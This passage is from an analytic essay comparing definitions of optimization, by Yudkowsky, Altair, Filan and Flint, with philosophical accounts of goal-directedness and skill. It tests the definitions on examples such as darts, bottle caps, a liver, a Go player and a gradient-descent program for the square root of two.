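Alex Altair, who has tried to make Yudkowsky's idea mathematically precise, works through a similar example in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). He observes that getting all heads scores one bit per toss, while getting fewer heads scores less than one bit per head.

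A person who gets twenty heads in a row by chance scores 20 bits, and so does a conjuror who can make the coin land heads every time. The formula uses only the ranking, the default probabilities and the outcome, which are the same for both. Likewise, a beginner who hits the bullseye with one throw in a hundred scores 6.6 bits for a lucky hit, and an expert's hit scores the same when measured against the same default.

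A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a single good or bad result might be due to luck. He proposed averaging the score over the outcomes expected when the optimizer is present. His example is a machine that works on a puzzle with eight possible states, of which one is solved, one is second best and six are equally bad. A machine that always solves the puzzle scores 3 bits every time. A machine that leaves it in a random state sometimes scores 3 bits, but averages only five-eighths of a bit.

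Averaging also distinguishes the expert darts player from the beginner. A miss scores zero bits, since every outcome is at least as good as a miss. The beginner therefore averages 0.07 bits a throw, while an expert who hits half the time averages 3.3. But this average describes what the player tends to do, so a single throw isn't enough to determine it.

### Weighing chance against its rivals

Yudkowsky's score measures how surprising an outcome would be if there were no optimizer, and he concludes that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence of one. Another commenter objected that whether an outcome is evidence of an optimizer also depends on how likely it would be if there were one. If we knew that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

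Altair's repair supplies the other half with Bayes' theorem, which says that the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is proportional to its prior probability (its probability before the evidence) times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Before any tosses, he gives a coin a probability of 0.999 of being fair and 0.0001 of always landing heads. Twenty heads in a row are certain if the coin always lands heads, but have a probability of less than one in a million if it is fair. After twenty heads, the coin is therefore about 105 times as likely to be one that always lands heads as a fair one.

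This leaves a probability of 0.0009 for everything else, such as a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. Such a coin gives twenty heads in a row about 12 percent of the time. If the whole 0.0009 went to that coin, it would end up slightly more probable than the coin that always lands heads. So a single run of tosses can make luck very unlikely without showing what else produced the heads. Another twenty heads would make the always-heads coin about 7.5 times as probable as the 90 percent coin.

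The same method also deals with the worry that an observer can pick the target afterwards. Altair admits that this worry applies to his own version of the measure. A fair coin is as likely to produce twenty heads as any particular jumbled sequence of twenty heads and tails, and someone who saw the jumbled sequence could suggest that the coin was bound to produce exactly that one. This hypothesis makes the evidence certain, but its prior probability is tiny.

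Altair sets the prior using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Each additional bit of program halves the prior probability. A program that lists twenty random tosses needs about twenty bits for the list, so its lower prior roughly cancels what it gains by predicting every toss. A short program can print twenty heads or the binary digits of pi, so a coin whose tosses spelled out pi would soon convince anyone who recognized the digits that the tosses weren't random. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so in practice observers rely on the rival explanations they have thought of themselves.

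How much one success proves depends on these priors. Suppose that one player in a thousand at a pub is an expert who hits the bullseye half the time, and the rest are beginners who hit it once in a hundred throws. If a stranger hits it with her first throw, the odds are still 20 to 1 that she is a beginner. If her first three throws all hit, the odds are 125 to 1 that she is an expert. If she follows the first hit with nine misses, the odds are more than 9,000 to 1 that she is a beginner.

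A lottery with a million tickets is a harder case. A win scores about 20 bits, as much as the run of heads, but if the chance that a given ticket holder has rigged the draw is one in a billion, the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 that the winner was lucky. A second win in an independent draw would reverse those odds. Without a second draw, the conclusion depends almost entirely on how likely people thought rigging was beforehand. The same is true of a general who fights only one battle, or of anyone else whose success nobody can repeat.

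A long series of successes can show that a player is skilled, but not that a particular hit was due to her skill. An expert's dart may also be blown off course by one gust and back by a second, like Sosa's arrow. Repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the successes could still come from the guardian angel who steers every shot into the basket, rather than from the player's ability.

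A coin that always lands heads also has a stable disposition, but hardly a skill. Yudkowsky says there is no need to describe such a coin as wanting to land heads, when we can just say that it always does. He reserves talk of optimization for cases where it is the better description, because we can predict where a system will end up but not the steps it will take to get there. He accepts that this depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a person's movements in detail and would have no need to think of them as aimed at anything. Altair, by contrast, counts a ball that rolls to the bottom of a basin as a weak case of optimization. He treats agents, which choose between uncertain outcomes, as a narrower class.

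### What an ordering leaves out

A ranking of outcomes does not show how much better one is than another. With three equally probable outcomes, the second best always scores 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

This matters when the results are uncertain. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gives the three outcomes values of 0, 3 and 4. One action always achieves the middle outcome, so it has an average value of 3 and an optimization power of 0.58 bits. Another has an equal chance of the worst and the best, so its average value is 2. But it scores 0 bits half the time and 1.58 bits the other half, for an average of 0.79. Averaging over runs was supposed to stop the measure from rewarding luck, but here it makes the gamble look more competent than the reliable action, even though the gamble is worth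 less on average.

A measure could fix this by using the values themselves, but only the ratios between their differences are meaningful. Doubling the three values, or adding ten to each, wouldn't change which gambles are worth taking, so it shouldn't change the measure either. *Optimisation Measures* lists six formal conditions. The score should change smoothly, be unaffected by rescaling the values or by adding a constant to them, be zero when an action leaves the average value unchanged, and rise with the average value, and the score for a mixture of two actions should be the corresponding mixture of their scores. The essay proves that any measure meeting all six is the average value, rescaled and shifted so that the default scores zero, so it has no advantage over asking how good the results are on average.

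One solution, from Scott Garrabrant, drops the condition about mixtures. He measures optimization by the smallest change to the default probabilities that would achieve a result at least as good on average. An action that causes great upheaval for a small gain therefore gets credit only for the gain. Altair sees less need for a remedy, because he thinks an optimizing process only has to move up an ordering, and only agents need to weigh how much better one outcome is than another. His position is consistent, but an ordering alone gives no basis for choosing between a reliable agent and a reckless one.

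*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) raises the question of when to score a system that keeps changing. If we score the last state, the result depends on when we stop watching. Scoring the best state reached favours systems that hit a peak once, and scoring the worst favours those that merely avoid decline. Scoring the best state is especially prone to rewarding luck. A process that jumps at random among eight equally likely states has about a 93 percent chance of reaching the best one at least once in twenty steps.

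One could instead convert the ranks into bits and add up the expected scores over time. According to the essay, however, the best optimizer is then simply the one that maximizes a sum of rewards, and it is unclear what the ordering contributes. Altair responds that only the final state counts. If an agent cares that something happened earlier, its memory of the event is part of the final state.

The score also depends on which outcomes are on the list. The best of eight outcomes scores 3 bits, but if we remember 1,016 worse ones and add them, the same outcome scores 10. Even when the list is fixed, knowledge can change the score by changing the probabilities. Altair describes space probes that land all over a planet hidden by fog and then, surprisingly, gather in a few places. The planet is covered with craters, and the probes have rolled to the bottom of them. Somebody who knew about the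 craters would have expected this and assigned the result far fewer bits.

Critics add that a small target need not be a difficult one. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one critic imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, although neither is harder to press. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay compares two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same, so only two outputs qualify. In the second, the output must be a file that plays a pleasant song, so an enormous number qualify. The first task therefore scores more, although a few lines of code can do it. Yudkowsky answers that it only seems easy because we see the solution at once, and that it would be harder for someone trying outputs at random. He is right about random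 guessing, but his answer confirms that the score measures how well a result compares with random guessing, not how much ability it took.

The default distribution raises another difficulty. Yudkowsky described a friend driving him to the airport, whose turns he can't predict although he is sure that they will arrive. To measure her optimization power, we compare her with someone who turns at random at each junction. But Yudkowsky actually expects her to get there, whichever way she turns. *Meaning & Agency*, in a passage that a reader quotes beneath *Optimisation Measures*, points out that we must therefore forget that the driver is an agent while keeping everything else we believe. We can do this only if we have already identified the agent, so the measure is better at checking a suspected optimizer than at finding one.

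### The difference a system makes

This makes explicit a comparison that was there from the start. The summary in a 2012 reposting of Yudkowsky's essay describes the power of a process as how improbable its goals would be without the process. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair also proposes a measure called "counterfactual optimization" for systems that would drift up or down the ordering anyway.

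In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan says that a system optimizes for a goal to the extent that the goal is achieved much better than it would be if the system didn't exist or acted randomly. This definition is appealing because it depends on the system's contribution and not just on the outcome. For example, a man who gets up early to summon the sun has not optimized for sunrise, because the sun would have risen without him.

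The definition can exclude luck, but only if we apply it to average results over many runs rather than to a single run. When the beginner hits the bullseye, the dart would not be there without her, and a randomly rearranged thrower would almost certainly have missed, so the definition credits her with optimizing on that run. Over many throws, her average is no better than a random thrower's, so the definition gives her no credit.

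Filan's counterexamples are a problem for both forms. The first is the lid of a water bottle. The lid reliably keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate, or spill when somebody knocked the bottle over, but it isn't optimizing for anything. It is a rigid object designed by someone who wanted the water to stay in. Filan credits Abram Demski with the idea.

He concedes that the example is weak against Yudkowsky, who could say that "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "optimizer". The concession makes him uneasy, though, because a program that pursues its goal clumsily, in ways that anyone could predict from its code, still seems to be an optimizer. So he adds a second example, his liver, which is too complicated to dismiss this way. If his liver vanished or its parts behaved at random, he would die and stop earning money. Given how the rest of his body works, it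 is hard to imagine anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. The definition therefore counts his liver as an excellent optimizer of his bank balance, although its actual functions are to clear toxins, make proteins and help with digestion.

The liver case resembles that of Turri's carafe, which stayed whole because it was fragile, although its staying whole didn't manifest its fragility. The bank balance likewise depends on the liver without manifesting the liver's abilities. A test based only on what would happen without the liver can't distinguish results that manifest its abilities from results that merely depend on it.

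Readers of Filan's essay proposed several repairs. One was to say that both objects are products of an optimizer, a designer in one case and evolution in the other. Filan agreed that this was important, but noted that the proposal as first worded would also make the earth's crust the product of something that optimizes for the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no Holiday Inns without the crust. Another repair was to say that the liver affects the bank balance only through health, and so is better described as optimizing for health. But the liver affects health through particular chemical changes, and if we keep moving back to the more direct effect, we end up saying that the liver optimizes for exactly what it physically does. The reader who suggested this repair saw the problem and wanted to prevent it by penalizing complicated goals, though how much complexity is too much may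 differ between a patient and a doctor.

A third reader compared the lid with an imaginary superintelligent one, equipped with tools and determined to stay on the bottle. Both normally keep the water in, but the superintelligent lid would do so even if people tried to remove it. On this view the ordinary lid isn't an optimizer because it keeps the water in under too few circumstances. Flint says his definition also resolves Filan's cases, but his is based on how a system evolves towards a target.

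Filan wanted a definition of optimization based on a system's inner workings. He worried that engineers might train a program that runs its own optimization towards a goal nobody had intended, and he wanted them to be able to detect this from the code before running it. He says he can recognize gradient ascent, a method that improves its score a little at every step, as an optimizer from how it works. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had developed such a definition.

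### A master in reserve

The lid and the liver make a difference but do not optimize. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan describes the reverse case, an optimizer that makes no helpful difference. He models the case on Frankfurt's stories about moral responsibility. In a story of this type, Alice seems responsible for choosing to shoot Bob, although a chip in her brain would have made her shoot him if she had decided against it.

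In Filan's version, he is playing Go rather well. He imagines the results of different moves and chooses those that make winning more likely. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, and would take over and play even better if Filan started to play terribly, died or vanished. Suppose Filan wins 70 percent of such games and Shin would win 99 percent. Removing or scrambling Filan would then raise his side's chance of winning by 29 percentage points. The definition implies that he is not optimizing to win, and comes close to implying that he is optimizing to lose.

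Playing many games doesn't help if Shin is there each time. The case doesn't depend on luck either, since Filan wins through his own skill. The backup is like the enemy who never acts in Kelp's story of Russell and the clock. Neta and Rohrbaugh say that a threat that is never carried out doesn't stop a person from knowing something. If they're right, Filan's case suggests that help that is never used doesn't stop a person from optimizing.

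One commenter on Filan's post questions whether this is a counterexample. The commenter argues that if Filan wanted his side to win by any means, refusing to let Shin play would be a failure of optimization, and that if he wanted to win by himself or to have fun, he is optimizing well for that. But Filan doesn't know that Shin is there, so he hasn't refused anything. The commenter also admits that the approach has trouble with mistaken agents. The commenter's example is a woman who presses a button because everyone has given her excellent evidence that it creates beautiful paintings, when it actually destroys them. Judged by the difference she makes, she is optimizing for the destruction of paintings. To identify her goal correctly, we would need to consider what her actions would achieve in the situations her evidence makes likely, which requires knowing what she believes.

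A defender could change the comparison and remove Shin along with Filan. Nobody would then play the moves and the side would lose, so Filan would make a large difference. But to justify removing Shin too, the defender must already know that Filan's thinking produced the win and that Shin was only standing by, and the definition was supposed to tell us which of them was optimizing. Engineers can reason this way about a hospital's main generator, which keeps the lights on even though a standby generator would start if it failed, because they already know which generator is running.

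## Optimization as robust convergence to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint treats everything involved as one physical system, including whatever does the optimizing and whatever it works on. He asks where that system ends up, and whether it still ends up there if somebody interferes. Unlike the test that Shin Jinseo spoils, his definition doesn't compare what happens with what would happen without the system.

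### The parts of the definition

Flint imagines a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, building materials and a blueprint. The configuration space is the set of all possible arrangements of the chamber's contents. The basin of attraction is the part of this space from which the builders would succeed, namely the arrangements that include healthy builders and usable materials. The target set is much smaller and contains only the arrangements in which a house matches the blueprint. A perturbation is a change made from outside during the work. For example, somebody might remove a wall at night, and the builders would replace it in the morning.

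An optimizing system tends to evolve into the target set from anywhere in the basin, and it still tends towards the same target set when something perturbs it. We can write this in the notation for dynamical systems, which are systems whose present state determines how they change. Let φₜ(x) be the configuration that the system reaches after time t if it starts at x and is left alone. The system optimizes for a target set T from a basin B if T is much smaller than B and, for every x in B, φₜ(x) approaches T as t grows. Flint notes that mathematicians call a target set an attractor.

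Every basin has an edge, and Flint says that a system pushed over it "dies". For example, if an intruder scrambles the atoms in the chamber so thoroughly that no builders are left, no house will appear.

Flint measures a system's robustness by how many dimensions we can perturb it along, and how far along each, without changing where it tends to go. A self-driving car can recover from being moved to another part of the road, but not from changes to critical parts of its computer's memory. A ball in a valley will roll to the bottom from wherever we put it, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so Flint counts the system with the robot as more robust. He treats optimization as a matter of degree and places the ball alone near the weak end.

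The robot also makes the system more fragile, because changing a single bit in the robot's memory could disable it or make it push the ball uphill. Flint points this out, but he gives no rule for weighing the new strengths against the new weaknesses. His judgment that the ball with the robot is more robust makes sense only if barriers matter more than flipped bits, so it depends on which perturbations we consider. His other two measures are duality, which is how clearly the system divides into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes, and retargetability, which is how easily the system can acquire a new target.

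### Computing the square root of two

Flint's main example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It uses the quantity (x² − 2)², which is 0 when x² is 2 and positive otherwise. The slope of this quantity at x is 4x(x² − 2), and the program repeatedly takes a small step downhill:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

It stops when the slope is smaller than 0.00000001 in size. This method is called gradient descent.

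If the program starts at 1.0, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The estimate keeps rising and settles near 1.41421. If somebody uses a debugger to change the estimate to 2.0 along the way, the slope there is 16, so the next estimate is 1.984, and the estimate then falls to the same answer. Flint remarks that this is unusual, since overwriting a variable in a running web server will probably make the server crash or give a wrong result.

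He also says that the first estimate can be "any number whatsoever", and he lists every number that the computer can represent as a possible start. This is wrong, as a calculation that he doesn't give shows. Each step multiplies x by 1.008 − 0.004x², so the fate of a starting number depends on its size:

| Starting estimate | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The slope is 0, so the program halts at once and returns 0 |
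| Between 0 and about 15.87 | It reaches √2 |
| Between about 15.87 and 22.4 | It reaches −√2 or √2, depending on the start |
| Above about 22.4 | The estimates grow until the program fails |

Negative starts behave the same way with the signs reversed, so starts between 0 and about −15.87 reach −√2. The multiplier is positive while x² is below 252, so a positive estimate stays positive. When x² is above 252, the next estimate has the opposite sign. A start of 16 goes to −0.256 and then settles at −√2, while a start of 21.5 goes to −18.08, then to 5.42, and settles at √2. Once x² is more than 502, every step moves the estimate farther from 0. For example, 23 goes to −25.5, then to 40.5, then to −225.

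The program also fails when it starts within about a billionth of 0, because the slope there is already small enough to trigger its stopping rule. In the standard 64-bit format, nearly half of all representable numbers are too close to 0, about half are too large, and fewer than 2 percent lead to either root. Without the stopping rule, starts near 0 would slowly move away from it, and about half of all representable numbers would lead to a root.

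None of this refutes the definition. We can put both roots in the target set, as Flint does for a ball in a valley with several low points, and say that the basin ends at about 22.4. In practice, nobody would choose a starting guess of 10⁻²⁰⁰. But whether this basin is "broad" depends on whether we count the guesses a person might make, count the numbers a computer can store, or measure length along the number line. The basin's edge also depends on the step size, which has nothing to do with the square root of two. With steps of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the edge falls to about 7.2.

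Flint claims that a program that runs for long enough will give the same answer, down to the last bit, with or without the perturbation. But the program as written stops slightly below √2 if it starts at 1.0 and slightly above √2 if somebody has overwritten the estimate with 2.0, so the two answers differ at about the ninth decimal place. When a reader asked about the last digit, Flint conceded that most numerical methods are not quite as stable as he had claimed.

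### Balls, trees and bottle caps

Flint applies the definition to a range of physical systems:

| System | Optimizing system? | Flint's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even after a push |
| Growing tree | Yes | It grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, even after losing branches |
| Moving billiard balls | No | Moving one ball changes where they all come to rest |
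| Satellite in orbit | No | A push puts it into a new orbit, and it doesn't return to the old one |
| Water in a capped bottle | No | The target set is no smaller than the basin |
| The whole universe | No, or only very weakly | Almost all configurations are already in the target set |

Flint's most striking example is a tree. He considers a sealed block of space, 100 metres on each side, that contains soil, air and one tree. Almost every possible arrangement of the block's atoms is a uniform haze. But if the atoms start out as a seed in good soil, they will become a mature tree, and if somebody cuts the trunk at its base, the tree can sprout another. Flint says that a tree can gather resources from a wider variety of environments than anything people have built. He rejects the idea that natural selection is the real optimizer, because it explains why such seeds exist but doesn't drive the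 growth of this one. He sets aside the question of whether optimization requires intentions, and the tree satisfies his definition without any.

Flint's verdict on the billiard balls depends on the target he has in mind. The balls have no tendency to end up in one particular arrangement. But if the target set is every arrangement in which all the balls are at rest on the table, the billiard table is an optimizing system. Whatever we do to the balls, friction brings them to rest, and the configurations in which they are all still are a tiny share of those in which they may have any speed. Friction also brings the ball in the valley to rest at the bottom, so Flint can hardly rule out stillness as a target on the grounds that friction produces it.

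The satellite raises a similar difficulty, and Flint is inconsistent about it. Later in the essay he uses a satellite in orbit to illustrate a limit cycle, a loop of states that all belong to the target set. His first verdict is right for an idealized satellite, since a limit cycle pulls nearby paths towards itself and an ordinary orbit does not. A reader of the essay adds that real satellites tend to lose height because of drag from the thin air, so they converge on being burnt debris on the earth's surface. If the satellite has thrusters that correct its course, it converges on its assigned orbit instead. The reader's first description treats the drag as part of the system and the thrusters as a perturbation, and the second does the reverse.

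Flint gives two reasons for excluding the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so it doesn't move from a larger set into a smaller one. And a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The same reader objects to the first reason because Flint chose a basin as small as the target set, and we could as well start from all the arrangements of water inside and outside the bottle. This objection is fair, but the second reason answers it, since an ordinary cap doesn't bring stray water back.

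If the bottle were in a sealed room and had a cap that let water molecules in but not out, all the water in the room would eventually end up in the bottle, and the system would be an optimizing one. (No passive cap could do this without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, but a powered one could.) Flint accepts a similar case, a container that collects water poured anywhere into it, and compares it with the ball rolling downhill. His definition therefore distinguishes the cap from things that merely resemble it, which Filan's comparison could not do. It also includes systems that nobody would call clever.

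### Plasticity and persistence

Philosophers had been working on almost the same idea since the 1940s. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) connects their interest with the spread of thermostats, speed governors and heat-seeking missiles. A missile follows its target around obstacles much as a falcon follows its prey. The philosophers wanted to explain this similarity without attributing a mind to the missile, and they looked for the answer in patterns of behaviour. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and a colleague made an early attempt in 1943 using negative feedback, the kind of control by which a thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets too warm.

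Tugby describes the core of the resulting theory in terms of plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if, within some range of disturbances, it adjusts to stay on course for the outcome. A falcon is plastic because it can reach prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it changes direction when the prey does. Flint's broad basin corresponds to plasticity, and his perturbation clause to persistence.

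The idea of plasticity comes from Richard Braithwaite, and Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* dates it to 1947. Braithwaite was concerned with the variety of causal chains that lead to one goal. Gerd Sommerhoff, whose book appeared in 1950, looked at how an action fits its circumstances. In what he called directive correlation, an earlier event affects both the action and the circumstances it has to meet, and across a range of such events the two still match, so the goal comes about. If a pigeon veers left, its position and the falcon's path both change, and the falcon catches it. If the pigeon had veered right, both would have been different and the falcon would still have caught it.

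Ernest Nagel, writing in 1961 and again in the 1970s, described self-regulating systems, in which changes in some variables compensate for changes in others and keep the system in a certain state. This description could also include a pendulum, which returns to hanging straight down after a push, and a ball in a bowl. Nagel wanted to exclude both, so he required the variables to be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment must not fix the values of the others at that moment. The position of a ball in a bowl fixes the force that pulls it back. By contrast, the laws of nature allow any combination of cold weather and muscle activity, and shivering goes with cold only because of how the body is organized.

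So Nagel excludes the ball that Flint includes. Nagel's view seems closer to how people talk, since people don't think that a ball in a bowl is trying to reach the bottom. But his condition is hard to apply, as Flint's program shows. The electronics allow the memory cells that hold the estimate and the slope to contain any pair of numbers, which suggests that the program meets the condition. If we hold the program's instructions fixed, however, the estimate determines the slope as strictly as the ball's position determines the force on it. The ball would also meet the condition if we let the shape of the bowl vary. Nagel wanted independence to help identify organized systems, but we can't tell whether two variables are independent until we decide what counts as a law and what counts as the system's organization.

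The biologist Daniel McShea has revived the approach as field theory. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) follows Nagel's later work and defines persistence as an entity's tendency to return to a trajectory after a perturbation, and plasticity as its tendency to find that trajectory from different starting points. McShea explains both through a larger structure, or field, that surrounds the entity and guides it. For example, a homing torpedo moves through the sound spreading from a ship, and the sound directs it wherever it starts or strays. Flint's program also fits this explanation, since it has a slope to follow at every number. The ball fits too, because the slope of the valley guides it and field theory doesn't require it to intend anything.

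Flint compares his definition with the work of other AI researchers and with dynamical systems theory, but not with these philosophers' accounts. His definition adds to theirs an explicit requirement that the target set be small compared with the basin, and a measure of how far the recovery extends. Tugby's account could in turn improve Flint's, because it counts something as a disturbance only if it would prevent the outcome when the system didn't compensate for it. Flint's program calculates the value of (x² − 2)² at every step but never uses it, so we could overwrite that variable with anything and get the same answer. If robustness is the number of dimensions along which we can perturb a system harmlessly, this useless variable adds to the program's robustness. Tugby's account excludes it, because the system has nothing to compensate for.

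### Goals that are never reached

The older theories had trouble accounting for failure. Braithwaite and others ascribed goals to systems observed to succeed in varied conditions, but a system can pursue a goal that it rarely or never reaches. A machine with badly adjusted feedback may keep overshooting its target and never recover. In another example, which Tugby takes from Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The cat is presumably after a mouse, but it would behave the same way if it were hoping for a bird.

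The obvious fix is to consider what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. Flint's definition already has this form, because it describes a tendency from every point in the basin, not a single run. If a storm destroys a tree in its second year, the tree was still an optimizing system, because it would otherwise have grown to full size.

But Tugby argues that it is hard to say what a goal-directed system would do without allowing counterexamples or being circular or trivial. Attempts to define dispositions such as fragility by what would happen to a glass if it were struck failed for the same reasons. If we say that the cat would catch the mouse in suitable conditions, we must define "suitable" without meaning "such that the cat succeeds". Tugby therefore considers whether being goal-directed is itself a kind of disposition, or power, that we can't reduce to facts about what would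 happen. This would be a considerable retreat for a theory meant to replace talk of goals with talk of mechanisms.

A reader of Flint's essay found the same gap by asking what it means to evolve "towards" a target. If the system has to reach the target, the overshooting machine has no target. If it only has to get closer, we need a measure of distance from the target. That measure ranks every configuration, so we may not need a target set at all.

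### A solver that finishes in one step

Another reader objects that the definition requires time to pass, but a mathematical optimization problem doesn't involve time. A program could minimize (x² − 2)² algebraically by setting its derivative, 4x(x² − 2), to 0, solving to get 0, √2 and −√2, and checking which of these give the lowest value. It never improves an estimate, so nothing converges. Yet it solves the same problem as Flint's program, and more accurately.

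Flint responded by asking why needing time should count against a definition. One defence, from a later discussion, is that the computer running the algebraic program still moves through a series of physical configurations, so we can treat the first one as the starting point. The reader who had raised the problem replied that the first configuration may have nothing to do with the target, while Flint's definition requires the target set to lie within the set of possible starting points.

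The defence can be made to work if the system includes the memory cell where the program writes its answer. The cell may contain any number at the beginning and contains √2 at the end, so the system does move from a broad set of states to a small one. But the solver fails the perturbation clause, because if somebody overwrites the cell afterwards, the wrong number stays there. If the solver instead runs in a loop, calculating and writing the answer again every second, the cell will recover from any number we put in it, including 30 and −1. Flint's own program cannot do this.

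Under Flint's definition, then, whether something is an optimizer depends on whether it repeats the work, not on whether it solves a problem. This makes sense for someone who wants to know which processes will keep pushing the world back towards some state, as people worried about powerful AI do, but it is a strange way to tell good solvers from bad ones. The repeated work can also be trivial. One commenter points to a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. By Flint's definition, we can make this program as strong an optimizer as we like by giving the variable more possible values.

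### Whether the perturbation clause adds anything

In a review printed beneath *The ground of optimization*, the reviewer calls the perturbation clause redundant. By the first half of the definition, the system reaches the target set from every configuration in the basin, so it will still reach the target set if a perturbation moves it to another configuration in the basin. For example, overwriting the estimate with 2.0 at the five-hundredth step has the same effect as starting the program at 2.0. The reviewer concludes that Flint has described an ordinary attractor and that the definition itself contains little new.

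The argument is valid if a configuration includes everything that affects what happens next. Flint insists on analysing complete physical systems, so the reviewer is right by Flint's own standards. The argument also applies to the philosophers' pair of terms, since a system that reaches its goal from every position a disturbance could put it in will recover from every disturbance.

People seldom describe a basin so completely, though. "Anywhere in the valley" gives the ball's position but not its speed, and a hard enough kick will send the ball over the ridge from well inside the valley. Testing the system by only placing the ball in different spots would miss this. The clause would also add something if the perturbations never stopped. The first half of the definition covers what happens after one change if the system is then left alone, but a ball kicked every second will never settle.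 Flint doesn't say how often a system has to cope with interference. If he did, his definition would be stricter than that of a basic attractor.

### How small is a small target set?

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin but gives no threshold. One commenter asks whether a target set that leaves out only one configuration of the whole space would qualify. Flint replies that optimization is a matter of degree, measured by the size of the target set relative to the basin. A rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe stays wherever we put it, so its target set equals its basin and its degree of optimization is zero.

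This ratio is easy to manipulate. A commenter proposes adding dummy variables to the description of a system and supposing they all go to 0 after every step. The basin becomes as large as we like while the target set stays the same size. The commenter suggests using the simplest description of the system, but doubts that two people who model the world differently would then agree.

Another commenter raises a more serious objection from physics. The entropy of a closed system, which reflects how many microscopic arrangements are consistent with what we can see of it, never tends to fall. So if a configuration specifies every atom, the target set should be no smaller than the basin. The commenter's example is a mushroom that grows from spores in a sealed container of soil and air. It looks as much like an optimizing system as the tree does, but vastly more arrangements of atoms are consistent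 with the mushroom, its surroundings and the heat it has given off than with the original soil.

Flint discusses a milder worry, that any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays into a uniform gas. He suggests assuming an outside source of power or setting a time limit. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* likewise allows that optimization may be a temporary feature of a system's path, since many physical systems eventually spread out over all the states open to them. These proposals don't address the mushroom, whose entropy rises while it grows. The definition works only if configurations are coarse, so that "the ball is at the bottom" counts as one configuration however the atoms in the valley are moving. Flint's examples all use coarse configurations in practice, although he says we should describe systems by the arrangement of their atoms. Somebody then has to choose the coarse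 description, and another commenter remarks that people recognize a target set partly because it looks to them like a natural group.

Other readers would replace the target set with a ranking of configurations, as in Yudkowsky's measure in bits. One of them imagines a traveller who wants to go as fast as possible, and so has no target speed. Flint admits that his definition handles such cases badly, but he fears that rankings would bring back the problem of targets picked afterwards. He calls it "quite dicey" to require that the ranking have a short description. He wants to keep the idea of a system that gets back on track when we push it. He thinks a ranking might capture this but doesn't claim to know how.

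### Optimization without learning

The reviewer's main objection is that Flint's definition leaves out learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent both optimizes and learns. It can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. A ball can do this only in a very weak sense, because it needs a valley, while a person who wants to reach the bottom can find out what sort of place they are in and how to get down. The reviewer warns that speaking only of the risks of optimization would group AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, although these problems call for very different solutions.

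This is a good objection to using the definition to identify the dangers of AI, but a weaker objection to using it to define optimization. Flint says that goal-directed agents are only a subset of optimizing systems. When a reader asked about a black hole swallowing a galaxy, he agreed that the galaxy would qualify and that he had not yet defined agency. The Dovetail group's *Defining optimization* similarly calls simple attractors a boring kind of optimization but still counts them as optimizers.

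The reviewer also asks for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, since Flint's example of a non-agent is a tree. Flint's square-root program seems to be such a system. It recovers from changes to its estimate, within the limits above, but it would keep computing the square root of two even if the user needed the square root of three.

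## Comparing skill and robust convergence as success across variations

Flint calls something an optimizing system because of what it would do from many starting points, not because of where it ends up once. Beddor and Pavese explain skill in much the same way in *Modal Virtue Epistemology*. Like Sosa, they take knowledge to be a kind of skilful performance. But they ask how often a performance would succeed in possible situations like the actual one, whereas Sosa asks whether it succeeded because of skill.

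### Skill as a rate of success

Beddor and Pavese begin by comparing an expert archer with a novice. In normal conditions, we expect the expert to hit the target more often. Many ranking systems, such as the Elo ratings in chess, depend on how often competitors win and lose. Movement researchers measure a person's ability to move a cursor onto a target by how far her success rate exceeds a baseline.

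Beddor and Pavese judge skill by possible attempts as well as actual ones, because a novice who shoots once in her life and happens to hit the bullseye has a perfect record without being skilled. On their definition, a performance is skilful if and only if it is "modally robust", meaning that it achieves its aim in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevantly close worlds in which the person does something sufficiently similar. The required proportion depends on the task. Hitting a home run is so hard that success in 8 percent of those worlds may be enough.

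For Beddor and Pavese, a person knows something if and only if her belief is skilful to the highest degree, meaning that it is true in all the relevantly close worlds. This amounts to the strict version of the safety condition. Pritchard also requires safety, but as a separate condition on knowledge that other skilful performances need not meet. Beddor and Pavese object that this leaves unexplained why both skill and knowledge depend on what would happen in other situations. On their view, both depend on modal robustness, and knowledge just requires more of it.

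They also have an argument for safety that doesn't rely on barns or lotteries. When a burglar finds jewels in a house, we explain his success better by saying that he knew they were there than by saying that he truly believed it. A good explanation should predict the success in a range of similar circumstances, and an unsafe belief would be false in some of them. The argument shows why people might care about safety, but it gives less support to the demand for truth in every close world, because a belief that was true in 98 percent of them would predict the burglar's success nearly as well.

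### One formula for both

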